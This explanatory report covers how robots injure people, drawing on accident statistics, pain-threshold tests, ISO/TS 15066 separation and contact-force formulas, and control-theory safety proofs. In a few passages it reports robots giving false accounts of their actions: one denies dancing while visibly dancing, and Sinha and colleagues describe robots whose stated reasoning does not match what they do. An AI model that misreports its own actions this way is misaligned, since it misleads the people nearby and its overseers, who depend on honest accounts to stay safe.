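# Robots near people: injury risk, explanation through motion and speech, and the safety guarantees that learned policies lack

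## Why a robot near people has more to explain than a program on a screen

Robot safety is the study of how to keep a moving machine from injuring the people around it, and robot explainability is the study of how those people can understand why it acts as it does. Research on explaining a machine's decisions is older than most robots that work among people. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) recounts that MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infectious diseases, could already answer users' questions about its conclusions. MYCIN's users could take as long as they liked over an answer, but people near a robot often cannot, and some have never heard of the robot approaching them.

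A record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to the robot industry's international federation (IFR, 2026). Shipments of professional service robots, which do useful work for people or equipment outside private households, rose by 24% that year to almost 250,000. Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are far fewer, but their numbers are growing quickly. Makers shipped more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 over the year to that point, and most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). This shift is recent, since entertainment, research and the production of training data still took over 60% of humanoids in the first half of the year, and service and guidance about 19%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar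 nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*.

### The control loop and its layers

Whatever its shape, a robot runs a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own joints, a program called the *controller* turns those measurements into motor commands, and the motors carry out the movement. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats many times a second. A robot usually has several controllers, with slow ones stacked on top of fast ones.

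Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the maker's own account from January 2026, describes a humanoid with three control layers. Given an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", the top layer interprets the words and the camera images and passes down a goal as numbers that no onlooker could read. The middle layer combines that goal with camera images, touch readings and joint positions to compute a target position for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer converts the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot on its feet. *KinetIQ*, from the company Humanoid, divides the work in a similar way. One of its layers turns desired poses into joint commands that respect balance and contact. The layer below also runs 1,000 times a second and yields when something pushes against the robot.

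The reasons for a movement are spread over these layers. The top layer holds the reason the robot went to the dishwasher. If its elbow swung out and hit someone on the arm, the reason may be in the bottom layer, in an adjustment that kept the robot from falling over, and the software may never have put that reason into words. Some failures come from the way layers interact. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that mismatched timing or data formats between a planner and the controllers below it can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone.

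Engineers used to write the bottom layer themselves, but Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a neural network of 10 million parameters. The company fitted the network to more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and trained it by trial and error in simulation. Such a network is a *learned policy*, a controller whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from an engineer's model of the machine. Nobody can read the network's parameters the way a patient engineer could read the code.

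A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as *π*(*A* | *o*). *o* is the robot's input at one moment: the images, the instruction and the state of its own joints. *A* is a chunk, or short run of future actions, and *π* gives the probability of each possible chunk given *o*. Chunks keep small errors from piling up and compensate for slow computation. RT-2, the first VLA, ran at one to three cycles a second, and Google's Gemini Robotics takes about 250 milliseconds from end to end.

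These policies can now do a good deal of housework, though not dependably. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's newer Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A comparison model that had not learned from Figure's data on human behaviour finished 9%. The 56% figure measures completed chores rather than danger, but it means that someone who has watched the robot succeed once has weak grounds for expecting it to succeed the next time.

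### What a body adds

A program that only shows text can mislead people or give them dangerous advice, but somebody has to read the text and act on it before anyone gets hurt, and that person may reconsider. A robot acts directly. Sinha and colleagues write that an attack on a chatbot typically yields harmful content, whereas an attack on a robot can have "immediate, irreversible real-world consequences". An ordinary malfunction can have the same consequences. Software that moves money or deletes files also acts directly, but banks can reverse some payments and backups can restore files.

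Unlike someone who opens a chatbot, a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot hasn't chosen to interact with it. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) summarises a street ethnography by Pelikan and colleagues, who watched bystanders step aside, change their pace and briefly give way so that robots could pass. People make these adjustments without knowing what the robots are. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) reports that New Yorkers who came across two trash-barrel robots wanted to know whether they were a product, an art project or public infrastructure, because the answer would have changed how they treated the robots.

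In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by, many of them commuters, walked past a robot without noticing it. The researchers added an animated flag pole, which made no significant difference, and then a sound, which drew more glances. So a designer cannot assume that a message on a robot's screen, or even a moving signal on its body, will reach the person who needs it.

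People who watch a robot will interpret its movements and appearance, whether or not anyone designed them to communicate. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot's hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, a change of plan or a failure, all of which look the same to an onlooker. People also tend to assume that soft robots are gentle and safe, but softness alone doesn't limit the force of a blow, which also depends on speed, weight and stored elastic energy. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot with eyes and hands can be rude, for instance by rolling its eyes at a user.

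A robot's speech does not necessarily make its movements easier to understand. In one conversation transcribed in *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a man asked a robot to stop dancing, but it carried on. The robot then told him which phrase to use. When he used it, the robot replied that it could not stop because it was not dancing. The man and the two people behind him, who had watched it dance moments earlier, burst out laughing, and the two onlookers described the robot as "trolling". Nobody was in danger, but if a robot's words contradicted the motion of a heavy arm in the same way, people would have no good way to decide whether to believe the words or the motion.

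### A budget of a second and a half

Suppose a person is 1.5 metres from a robot and the gap closes at 1 metre a second, a slow walking pace. They touch after 1.5 seconds. If the robot speaks at 150 words a minute, an eight-word sentence such as "I am turning left to reach the sink" takes 3.2 seconds. When they touch, the person has heard "I am turning" and most of "left".

Both speeds are assumed round numbers, but talking faster would not solve the problem. To fit the sentence into 1.5 seconds, the robot would have to speak at 320 words a minute, and the listener would still have no time left to move. Kadam and Parsa also list a computing delay of 250 milliseconds for Gemini Robotics, so a sixth of the time and 25 centimetres of the gap are gone before the robot's motion responds to a camera image.

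The robot can recover some of the time by speaking earlier or slowing down. If it can foresee the encounter and starts its sentence when the person is 4.2 metres away, it finishes with one second to spare. If it slows down so that the original 1.5 metres closes at 0.4 metres a second, it has 3.75 seconds, which is just enough for the whole sentence. There is time to shout "Stop!" in any case, but that warns the person without giving a reason.

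An explanation in words therefore has to come before or after the danger, and during it people have to understand the robot from its motion. Pagliarani and colleagues approach the problem from design and reach much the same division. They want robots to make themselves understandable mainly through motion, with lights, sounds or speech clearing up what remains ambiguous early enough for people to respond. They also propose structured first sessions in which users learn the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. These sessions suit an owner or an employee, but they don't help a commuter who walks past without looking up and has only the robot's motion to go on.

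### Who is asking

Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency* says that an elderly person using a care robot does not need the same understanding of it as the engineer who repairs it. The five groups it lists are users, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society. For a robot that moves among people, a slightly different division is more useful, one that separates people within its reach by how much they know about it.

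| Who | What they ask | When the answer is of use |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Is it going to come my way? | Within a second or two |
| Co-worker | When will it reach for the part, and where should my hands be? | In training, then at every handover |
| Operator | Why has it stopped, and is it safe to restart? | Within seconds or minutes |
| Safety engineer | What will it never do, and on what assumptions? | Before first use and after each change to the software |
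| Accident investigator | What did it sense and command just before the injury? | Afterwards, from records |

An answer that helps one of these people can be useless to another. The investigator wants a log of joint commands at 1,000 entries a second, which would mean nothing to a bystander. The bystander only needs to see the robot swerve smoothly and obviously to the left, but that swerve gives the safety engineer no basis for guaranteeing how the robot will behave tomorrow.

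### Explanation, prediction and guarantee

The table contains different kinds of questions, which the literature does not always distinguish. Wallkötter and colleagues define explainability as a robot's ability to give information about its inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. This includes information about the robot's reasoning, its view of its surroundings and its plans. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviewed proposed methods for producing explanations and found no consensus on what the concept means.

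In this report, an *explanation* tells someone why the robot acts as it does. A *prediction* is a person's correct expectation of what the robot will do next. Researchers who study prediction from motion distinguish legibility from predictability. Legibility is how early an onlooker can infer the robot's goal, and predictability is how well the motion matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that the robot stays within stated limits as long as stated assumptions hold.

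Pagliarani and colleagues give a simple form for one such limit. Let *F* be the force of contact between robot and person, and *F*max the largest force allowed in that situation. The safety margin is

*ρ* = 1 − *F* / *F*max

If the limit were 100 newtons, a push of 60 newtons would leave a margin of 0.4, and a push of 120 newtons would give −0.2, a violation. A guarantee about contact force is a proof that *ρ* never falls below zero. The same paper stresses that such a proof is only as good as the model of contact and injury behind it. For example, a proof that assumes a healthy adult's forearm does not cover a premature infant's head.

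A robot can have any one of the three without the other two. Take an arm that hands cups across a kitchen counter.

Suppose a robot's maker has proved that the robot cannot press on anyone harder than the limit, but a learned policy moves it along a different, jerky path each time, with no explanation. The person at the counter may well refuse to stand there despite the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot that never causes a hazard can still feel unsafe to people who cannot predict its response.

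A robot arm could follow exactly the same path every time, including a detour to the left that nobody can explain. After ten repetitions, anyone could predict its next movement. But nothing would limit its force, so a child who reaches across the path may still get hurt by a movement that everyone predicted.

A robot arm might truthfully announce that it is reaching for the blue cup because someone asked for tea, but people nearby still wouldn't know which way its elbow will swing or how hard it could hit them.

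The last case assumed that the announcement was true. Sinha and colleagues describe robots whose actions don't match their stated reasoning, and others that do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. A false explanation can be worse than silence because it can lead the listener to stand in the wrong place.

All of this requires several kinds of evidence. Accident records and impact tests show how robots hurt people and how much force a body can take. Control theory supplies safety proofs, including some based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a robot may approach the edge of its permitted states. Trials of learned policies, and of the monitors engineers place around them, show how far such guarantees hold when a neural network chooses the movements. Experiments with human participants test what people can predict from a robot's motion and what they gain from its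 spoken or written reasons. Some researchers have begun to examine the internal workings of the networks. Standards and laws determine how much of this a manufacturer has to show, and to whom.

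## How robots injure people: accident records and impact tests

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was malfunctioning, so Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The vehicle was still running. No one found his body for half an hour (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*).

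Two years later, in Japan, a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada went in to repair a robot arm. He jumped over the safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the robot's power. He accidentally started the arm, and it crushed him. Colleagues who saw it happen did not know how to stop the arm.

In 1984 a 34-year-old American who operated a die-casting machine crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor and was crushed by the back end of a robot. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier and, according to Posch, apparently thought of the back end as the safe side. Investigators reported in CDC (1985), a bulletin of the US public health agency, that a fixed pole stood close enough to the robot to create a pinch point, and that neither he nor his co-workers seemed to have recognised the danger. The bulletin called his death the first documented robot-related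 fatality in the United States, so the government's safety researchers apparently had no record of Williams, who died six years before the bulletin was published.

### Who gets hurt, and how

The most careful US count of later deaths is a National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) study, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot had played a part. That left 41 deaths in 26 years. Thirty-five of the dead were men. Thirty-two of the deaths happened in manufacturing, including 12 in plants that make vehicles and other transport equipment. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary and seven were mobile.

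Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen of those descriptions name the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. A robot that has stopped because of a blockage may restart as soon as the worker clears it, and a robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one without power. One man died while pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift, which restarted and crushed him.

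According to the official injury codes, running machinery caught or compressed 25 of the 41 victims, and objects or equipment struck only five, although Layne's summary describes most of these deaths as robots "striking" people. The rest were transport incidents and a handful of other cases. Most victims were therefore trapped, and few died from a blow that left them free to move away. It follows, as Layne advises, that people should stay out of a traditional industrial robot's enclosure, and that before anyone enters for a non-routine job, workers should shut off all power and lock the switch so that no one can restore it.

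Nonfatal injuries follow a somewhat different pattern. US employers must report any worker's hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents among these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The paper recommends guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, which a sensor that can detect a whole person may still miss.

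Minor injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, reviewed claims to the state's public insurer and identified 1,076 that involved robots. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or was away from work for a week or less. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million. In one claim, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

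*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

| Record | Where and when | What gets a case into the record | Cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | A death at work | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | A severe injury that the employer reported | 77 | About 10 |
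| *Critical Hazard Factors* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | A reported injury to a robot operator | 369 | About 35 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | A claim to the state insurer | 1,076 | 54 |

One American state had five times as many cases a year as the whole country did in Sanders and colleagues' data, because a cut that needs stitches is enough for a claim. None of these totals alone can be taken as the number of people robots injure.

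### What the counts leave out

The Ohio claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and those from manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee numbers for all the firms. If the number of people working near robots in those firms had doubled, the risk to each of them would have dropped by far more than the claims did, but if it had fallen by three quarters, the risk would have gone up. An engineer who wants to promise that a new robot is safer than an old one needs to know how many hours people spent within its reach, and none of the four records includes those hours.

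A fifth of the Ohio claims came from overexertion, such as lifting parts onto a robot's fixture, and another tenth from slips, trips and falls. In at least 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time. The reviewers classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative", but they based that label on the application, and the applications included ordinary assembly, material handling and welding. In more than half of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot had stood in a cage. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether collaborative arms, the newer kind sold for work beside people, are more dangerous than caged ones.

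Even counts of robot-related deaths disagree. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports that NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 between 1992 and 2015, while Layne found 41 over a longer period. The federal coding system had no separate category for robots, so the total depends on the search terms and on what the researcher counts as a robot. Layne thinks 41 is probably an undercount. State investigators face the same difficulty. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how investigators in Washington State search their injury data for keywords to find injured workers.

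The largest gap in these records is that they leave out members of the public, the people this report is mostly about. Three of the records cover workers and the fourth covers robot operators, so none would include a pedestrian who trips over a delivery robot or a child hit by a humanoid in a shopping centre. The records also describe mostly fixed industrial machines that repeat a programmed path. They give good grounds for predicting that someone will get hurt while unjamming a robot that still has power, but almost none for predicting how a robot with a learned policy will hurt someone in a living room.

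### The Figure AI lawsuit

Some information about newer robots has come from lawsuits instead. On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in northern California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he took safety concerns to its executives.

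According to Futurism's account of the complaint, Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02, a model that had worked on a BMW assembly line. He says it moved at "super-human speed" and produced impacts twenty times higher than the threshold of pain. He put the force at more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull.

Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed the plaintiff for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. A spokesperson said the company would discredit the allegations in court. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

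Even if a court accepts Gruendel's measurements, interpreting them will require knowing which pain threshold he used and how the robot was moving. Pain thresholds vary with the part of the body and the shape of the object that hits it, so "twenty times" means little without the specific threshold. If the robot was moving as fast as its motors allowed, rather than doing a normal task, the test would show what the hardware can do to a person but not how likely that is to happen. The company's reported answer addresses why Gruendel lost his job and offers no competing measurements.

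### Crash tests and pain thresholds

Laboratory tests can supply the details that accident reports lack, because researchers choose the speed, the tool and the point of contact. Since they cannot deliberately injure people, researchers measure damage to materials that feel no pain and ask volunteers to report pain from contact that must not injure them.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with a lightweight KUKA arm. The researchers staged fast movements and contact with sharp tools, including a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. They ran the robot both without collision detection and with a force sensor that stopped the arm automatically. Most of the targets were lamb tissue and artificial skin, though in some trials the robot touched a human arm under controlled conditions. Without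 collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue, even though the arm was lightweight.

Researchers have relied on volunteers to study blunt contact. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a project with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds. The researchers slowly pressed a small, square-edged plunger against the body to find limits for force and pressure. In this *quasi-static* test, the load builds up gradually and stays on, as it does when a machine squeezes someone against a table.

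A slow squeeze is a poor model of *transient* contact, in which a moving robot arm bumps into someone and bounces off. Earlier research had indicated that people tolerate a higher load if it is brief, and that the size and shape of the contact surface also matter. DGUV (2019) therefore set out to measure impact and clamping separately, with probes of different shapes. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German institute for factory research, tested more than 100 people in a series of such studies. Its researchers delivered impacts with a pendulum and imitated pinching with an algometer, which presses on the skin with a measured force. They used the results to calculate force and pressure limits for 29 parts of the body.

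Those 29 body parts come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets contact limits for each body part, generally one for sustained contact and a higher one for brief impacts. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, incorporates its content.

*Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports the view behind the Fraunhofer collision tests that a limit set where pain begins would be too low, forcing robots to move so slowly that they lost much of their usefulness. People do put up with small knocks from each other and from furniture. But volunteers can report pain before any damage occurs, so a limit based on pain leaves a margin below injury. A limit based on injury would allow faster robots, but researchers would have to find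 where injury begins without injuring a living person. The choice also depends on who would be hurt, since a factory worker who gets a painful knock twice a year has at least agreed to work with the robot, unlike a passer-by.

### Keeping apart

ISO/TS 15066 offers two main ways to protect a person who shares a space with a moving robot. One is to stop the robot before the person can reach it, and the other is to allow contact but limit how hard it can be.

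To keep robot and person apart, engineers calculate a protective separation distance and make the robot slow down or stop whenever the real distance becomes smaller. The distance is a sum of six terms:

*S* = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

Suppose an arm moves towards someone at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to its sensors and then needs 0.3 seconds to brake. If the sensors do not measure the person's walking speed, engineers following the specification use 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. The other values are assumed for this example.

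| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s for 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| *S*r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1 m/s for 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| *S*s | How far the robot travels while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| *Z*d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
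| *Z*r | Possible error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |

The total is 1.86 metres. Nearly half of it is *C*, because the floor-level scanner in this example detects legs but not an outstretched arm. A sensor that could detect a hand and reduce *C* to 0.10 metres would shorten the distance to 1.11 metres. This is a practical reason to develop the systems Sanders and colleagues call for, which detect individual hands and feet. Besides protecting fingers, they let people and robots work closer together.

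The distance would also grow, to 2.25 metres, if the robot had to wait for a large model to process the camera image and this took 0.25 seconds, as in Gemini Robotics, instead of 0.1 seconds. A designer would do better to let the sensor trigger the brakes directly.

A distance of 1.86 metres may be acceptable in a spacious factory, but in a kitchen the robot would freeze nearly every time somebody came in. Pagliarani and colleagues also criticise systems that rely only on avoidance, because they can halt or withdraw so often that people and robots can no longer do anything useful together. A robot that helps someone out of a chair cannot keep its distance because it has to touch them. The formula also relies on the robot being able to stop safely, which is easy for an arm bolted to a table but much harder for a balancing robot.

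### Limiting contact

ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple physical model to calculate how fast a robot may be moving when it hits a person. The model treats the body part the robot hits as a spring with a mass behind it.

When the robot arrives, the spring compresses until robot and body are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force reaches its peak, and the spring has absorbed all the energy of their motion relative to each other. In symbols:

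½ *μv*² = *F*² / 2*k*

Here *v* is the speed at which robot and person meet, *F* the peak force and *k* the stiffness of the body part. The symbol *μ* stands for the *reduced mass*, which combines the effective mass of the person, *m*H, with that of the robot, *m*R:

*μ* = *m*H *m*R / (*m*H + *m*R)

Solving for the speed gives

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

For the chest, the specification allows a peak force of 280 newtons in a brief impact and gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The specification takes a robot's effective mass to be half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of its load. If that is 10 kilograms, *μ* is 400 / 50, or 8 kilograms, and the greatest permitted speed is 280 / √200,000, or about 0.63 metres a second, which is slower than most people walk. The chest would compress by about 11 millimetres, and the robot and person would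 separate after less than a tenth of a second.

The energy in this collision is just under 1.6 joules, about what a one-kilogram bag of sugar has after falling 16 centimetres. The energy at the limit, *F*² / 2*k*, does not depend on the robot's mass, so a heavier robot has to move more slowly to stay within it. With an effective mass of 2 kilograms the robot could move at 1.28 metres a second, and with 66 kilograms at 0.35. No robot would have to go slower than 0.28, however heavy it was. When the robot is much heavier than the person, *μ* approaches the person's own 40 kilograms, and extra weight makes hardly any difference because the person's body gets pushed away.

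The engineer can therefore promise that a blunt bump will stay under the limit if the arm never exceeds 0.63 metres a second near people and the model of the chest is accurate. The promise holds whatever the software does, provided that something independent of the software enforces the speed.

### Why clamping is worse

The person in the example above was free to move. If their back is against a wall, their body can't recoil, so the calculation uses the robot's full 10 kilograms instead of the reduced mass of 8. The permitted speed for a 280-newton peak drops only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.56 metres a second, so the first instant of contact is not the main problem.

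In a free impact, robot and person separate within a fraction of a second, but a robot that clamps someone can keep pushing after the initial contact. A robot that can hold up a 15-kilogram load can push upward with roughly 150 newtons for as long as it has power. The specification's limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 newtons, half the limit for an impact. A stronger industrial robot could exceed that limit many times over, and slowing it down would hardly help, since a press can crush a hand just as thoroughly when it closes slowly.

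This helps explain Layne's figures, in which people caught or compressed by running machinery outnumbered those struck by objects five to one. It also affects what a robot should do after it detects a collision. An arm that freezes may keep the person pinned, as Urada was while his colleagues searched for a way to turn the machine off. It is much better for the robot to back away or slacken its joints enough for a person to push it aside. Designers can also remove places where a person could be clamped, for example by leaving a hand's width between an arm's links or moving a fixed pole out of the robot's range.

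### When the robot falls on someone

Going slack is not a safe response for a humanoid that is standing up. Take one that weighs 66 kilograms and whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres as it topples. Its weight alone releases

*E* = *mgh* = 66 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 518 joules

or about 330 times the energy of the permitted bump to the chest. If just 1% of it went into somebody's chest through the same kind of blunt contact, that would still be three times too much.

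The robot also falls quickly. If it behaves like a uniform rod 1.6 metres tall that pivots at its feet, the top of its head reaches the floor at almost 7 metres a second, eleven times the speed allowed for the arm. It would hit someone lying or crawling on the floor at near that speed. It would reach a standing adult earlier in its fall, when it is moving more slowly, and the adult might be able to push it aside.

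The contact limit is based on pain, and people survive much larger loads, so such a fall is not necessarily 330 times as harmful as the bump. A person of the same weight who faints releases about the same energy, and most of it goes into the floor. But people who stumble usually put out their hands and try to avoid anyone below them, while a humanoid that loses power does neither unless an engineer has designed how it falls. Limiting the speed and force of its arms does not reduce this hazard, because gravity causes the fall. Stopping a humanoid without making it collapse is a separate problem, which safe fallbacks such as sitting or kneeling partly solve.

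### People and tools outside the limits

The contact limits came from tests on healthy adults and were meant for workplaces. Homes and streets also contain small children, people with brittle bones and people who cannot get out of the way. A limit that protects a machinist from a painful bruise may not protect a toddler from a fracture, and the model strengthens this concern.

The chest calculation can't be used to set a safe speed for a child without data on how much force a child's chest can take and how stiff it is, and the adult tests provide neither number. If an engineer changes only the effective mass, from 40 to 10 kilograms, the reduced mass falls to 5 kilograms and the permitted speed rises from 0.63 to 0.79 metres a second. This arithmetic is correct, because a lighter body recoils more easily and so the peak force is lower, but it doesn't account for the child's injury threshold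 or chest stiffness.

Height also matters, because an arm that passes an adult at chest height may be level with a child's head, and ISO/TS 15066 does not allow moving impacts to the head. The separation distance can also be too short for a child. A child running at 3 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the earlier example needs to stop, almost twice the allowance for a walking adult.

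Because researchers can't repeat the pendulum tests on children or frail patients, they would have to close these gaps with computer models, injury records and tests on substitute materials. All of these leave more uncertainty than asking volunteers when an impact becomes painful. Pagliarani and colleagues sensibly conclude that a manufacturer's safety claim should name the users, task, surroundings and kinds of contact it covers. Standards bodies are still working on what to require of humanoids. Until there are limits for children, a manufacturer that wants to sell robots to families has good reason to choose limits well below the industrial ones, though nobody can yet say exactly how far below.

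A force limit alone is not enough for sharp objects, because the injury they cause depends on pressure. A push of 280 newtons spread over a padded surface of 50 square centimetres produces a pressure of 5.6 newtons per square centimetre. Through a screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 square centimetres, the same push produces 2,800 newtons per square centimetre, five hundred times as much. At the same speed, force and energy, the pad leaves at most a bruise, while the screwdriver pierces the skin. ISO/TS 15066 therefore limits pressure as well as force, but its pressure limits come from blunt probes, and Pagliarani and colleagues note that contact with sharp tools needs its own criteria.

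A household robot that picks up a knife during a task can cut someone, even though its arm weighs about the same as before and moves at the same speed. A program that checks only speed and force would not detect this change, so the robot has to recognise what it is holding. While the robot holds the knife, its maker cannot rely on contact limits and has to make sure it keeps the blade away from people.

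## What control theory proves, and on what assumptions

The chest calculation promised a mild bump, provided that something kept the arm below 0.63 metres a second near people. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, can prove that something does. Every such proof starts from a *model*, an equation for how the robot's *state* changes. The state is a list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, such as its position, joint angles and speeds. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, uses a form that fits most robots:

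*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *x* is the state, a dot over a letter means its rate of change, and *u* is the command to the motors. *f*(*x*) is what the robot would do without commands, such as coast or fall, and *g*(*x*) is the effect the motors have. Engineers have four main tools for deriving a guarantee from such an equation, which differ in what they guarantee and how much computing they need.

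### Lyapunov functions: coming back to rest

If someone bumps a humanoid, it should return to its standing pose and not sway more and more widely. To prove that it will, an engineer looks for a *Lyapunov function*, a number *V* that is zero at the standing pose, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the robot moves. *V* often resembles energy that friction drains away. Cosner pictures the state sliding towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface.

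Take a robot hand whose controller moves it back towards its target at a speed of twice the remaining error per second, so that *ẋ* = −2*x*. Choose *V* = *x*². Then

*V̇* = 2*xẋ* = −4*x*² = −4*V*

*V* shrinks at a rate proportional to its current value, so it decays exponentially. If someone pushes the hand 10 centimetres off target and lets go, the hand is 1.4 centimetres from the target after one second and 0.2 centimetres after two.

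Checking a Lyapunov function takes very little computation, but there is no general method for finding one. The guarantee often covers only starting points within some distance of rest, so a hard enough shove can still knock over a balancing robot. If the disturbance continues, as when someone leans on the robot, Cosner shows that the state settles in a region around the resting pose, and that a stronger disturbance makes the region larger. The proof does not restrict the path back to rest, so an arm can hit someone in the face on the way.

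### Passivity: no net energy into a contact

A robot that helps someone out of a chair stays in contact with them for several seconds, and a badly tuned controller can make the pair of them shake. A robot is *passive* if it can never give out more energy than it had stored and has since received. Let *S* be its stored energy, *F* the force with which the person pushes on it and *v* the speed of the contact point in the direction of the push. The condition is

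*Ṡ* ≤ *Fv*

Suppose the controller makes a hand of mass *m* behave as if a spring of stiffness *k* and a damper of strength *b* held it in place. When a person pushes it with force *F*, the hand obeys *mv̇* = *F* − *kx* − *bv*, where *x* is its displacement and *v* its velocity. Its stored energy, *S* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², changes at the rate *Ṡ* = *Fv* − *bv*². The first term is the power the person puts in, and the second is the power the damper removes. The stored energy therefore can't grow faster than the person supplies it, which makes the hand passive, so it can't add energy of its own to a growing shake.

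This property is easy to monitor. In each cycle the controller multiplies force by speed, adds the result to a running total, and increases damping if the total shows that the robot has given out too much energy. Delay is the usual reason a robot loses the property. If the software imitates a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre but reacts 10 milliseconds late, it pushes back too weakly as the spring is pressed in and too strongly as it is let out. Someone who presses it in by 5 centimetres and lets it out again, at 20 centimetres a second, gets back about 0.2 joules more than they put in.

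Pagliarani and colleagues caution that guarantees of stability, passivity or energy usually do not ensure that a robot stays below an injury threshold. A 5-kilogram arm raised by 1 metre stores 49 joules, about thirty times the energy permitted in an impact to the chest. The arm can release all of that energy onto someone's head while remaining passive.

### Control barrier functions: never leaving the safe set

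A person standing beside a robot cares less about where it comes to rest than about where it never goes. Let *h* be a number that is positive while the robot is inside its *safe set*, the states its designers permit, zero on the edge and negative outside. It is a *control barrier function* if the motors can always satisfy

*ḣ* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Suppose *h* is in metres and *α* is 2 per second. When *h* is 1 metre it may fall at up to 2 metres a second, when it is 10 centimetres it may fall at 0.2, and at zero it may not fall at all. Solving the inequality gives *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)*e*^(−*αt*), which gets smaller and smaller without ever becoming negative. The robot can approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow its approach as it gets there.

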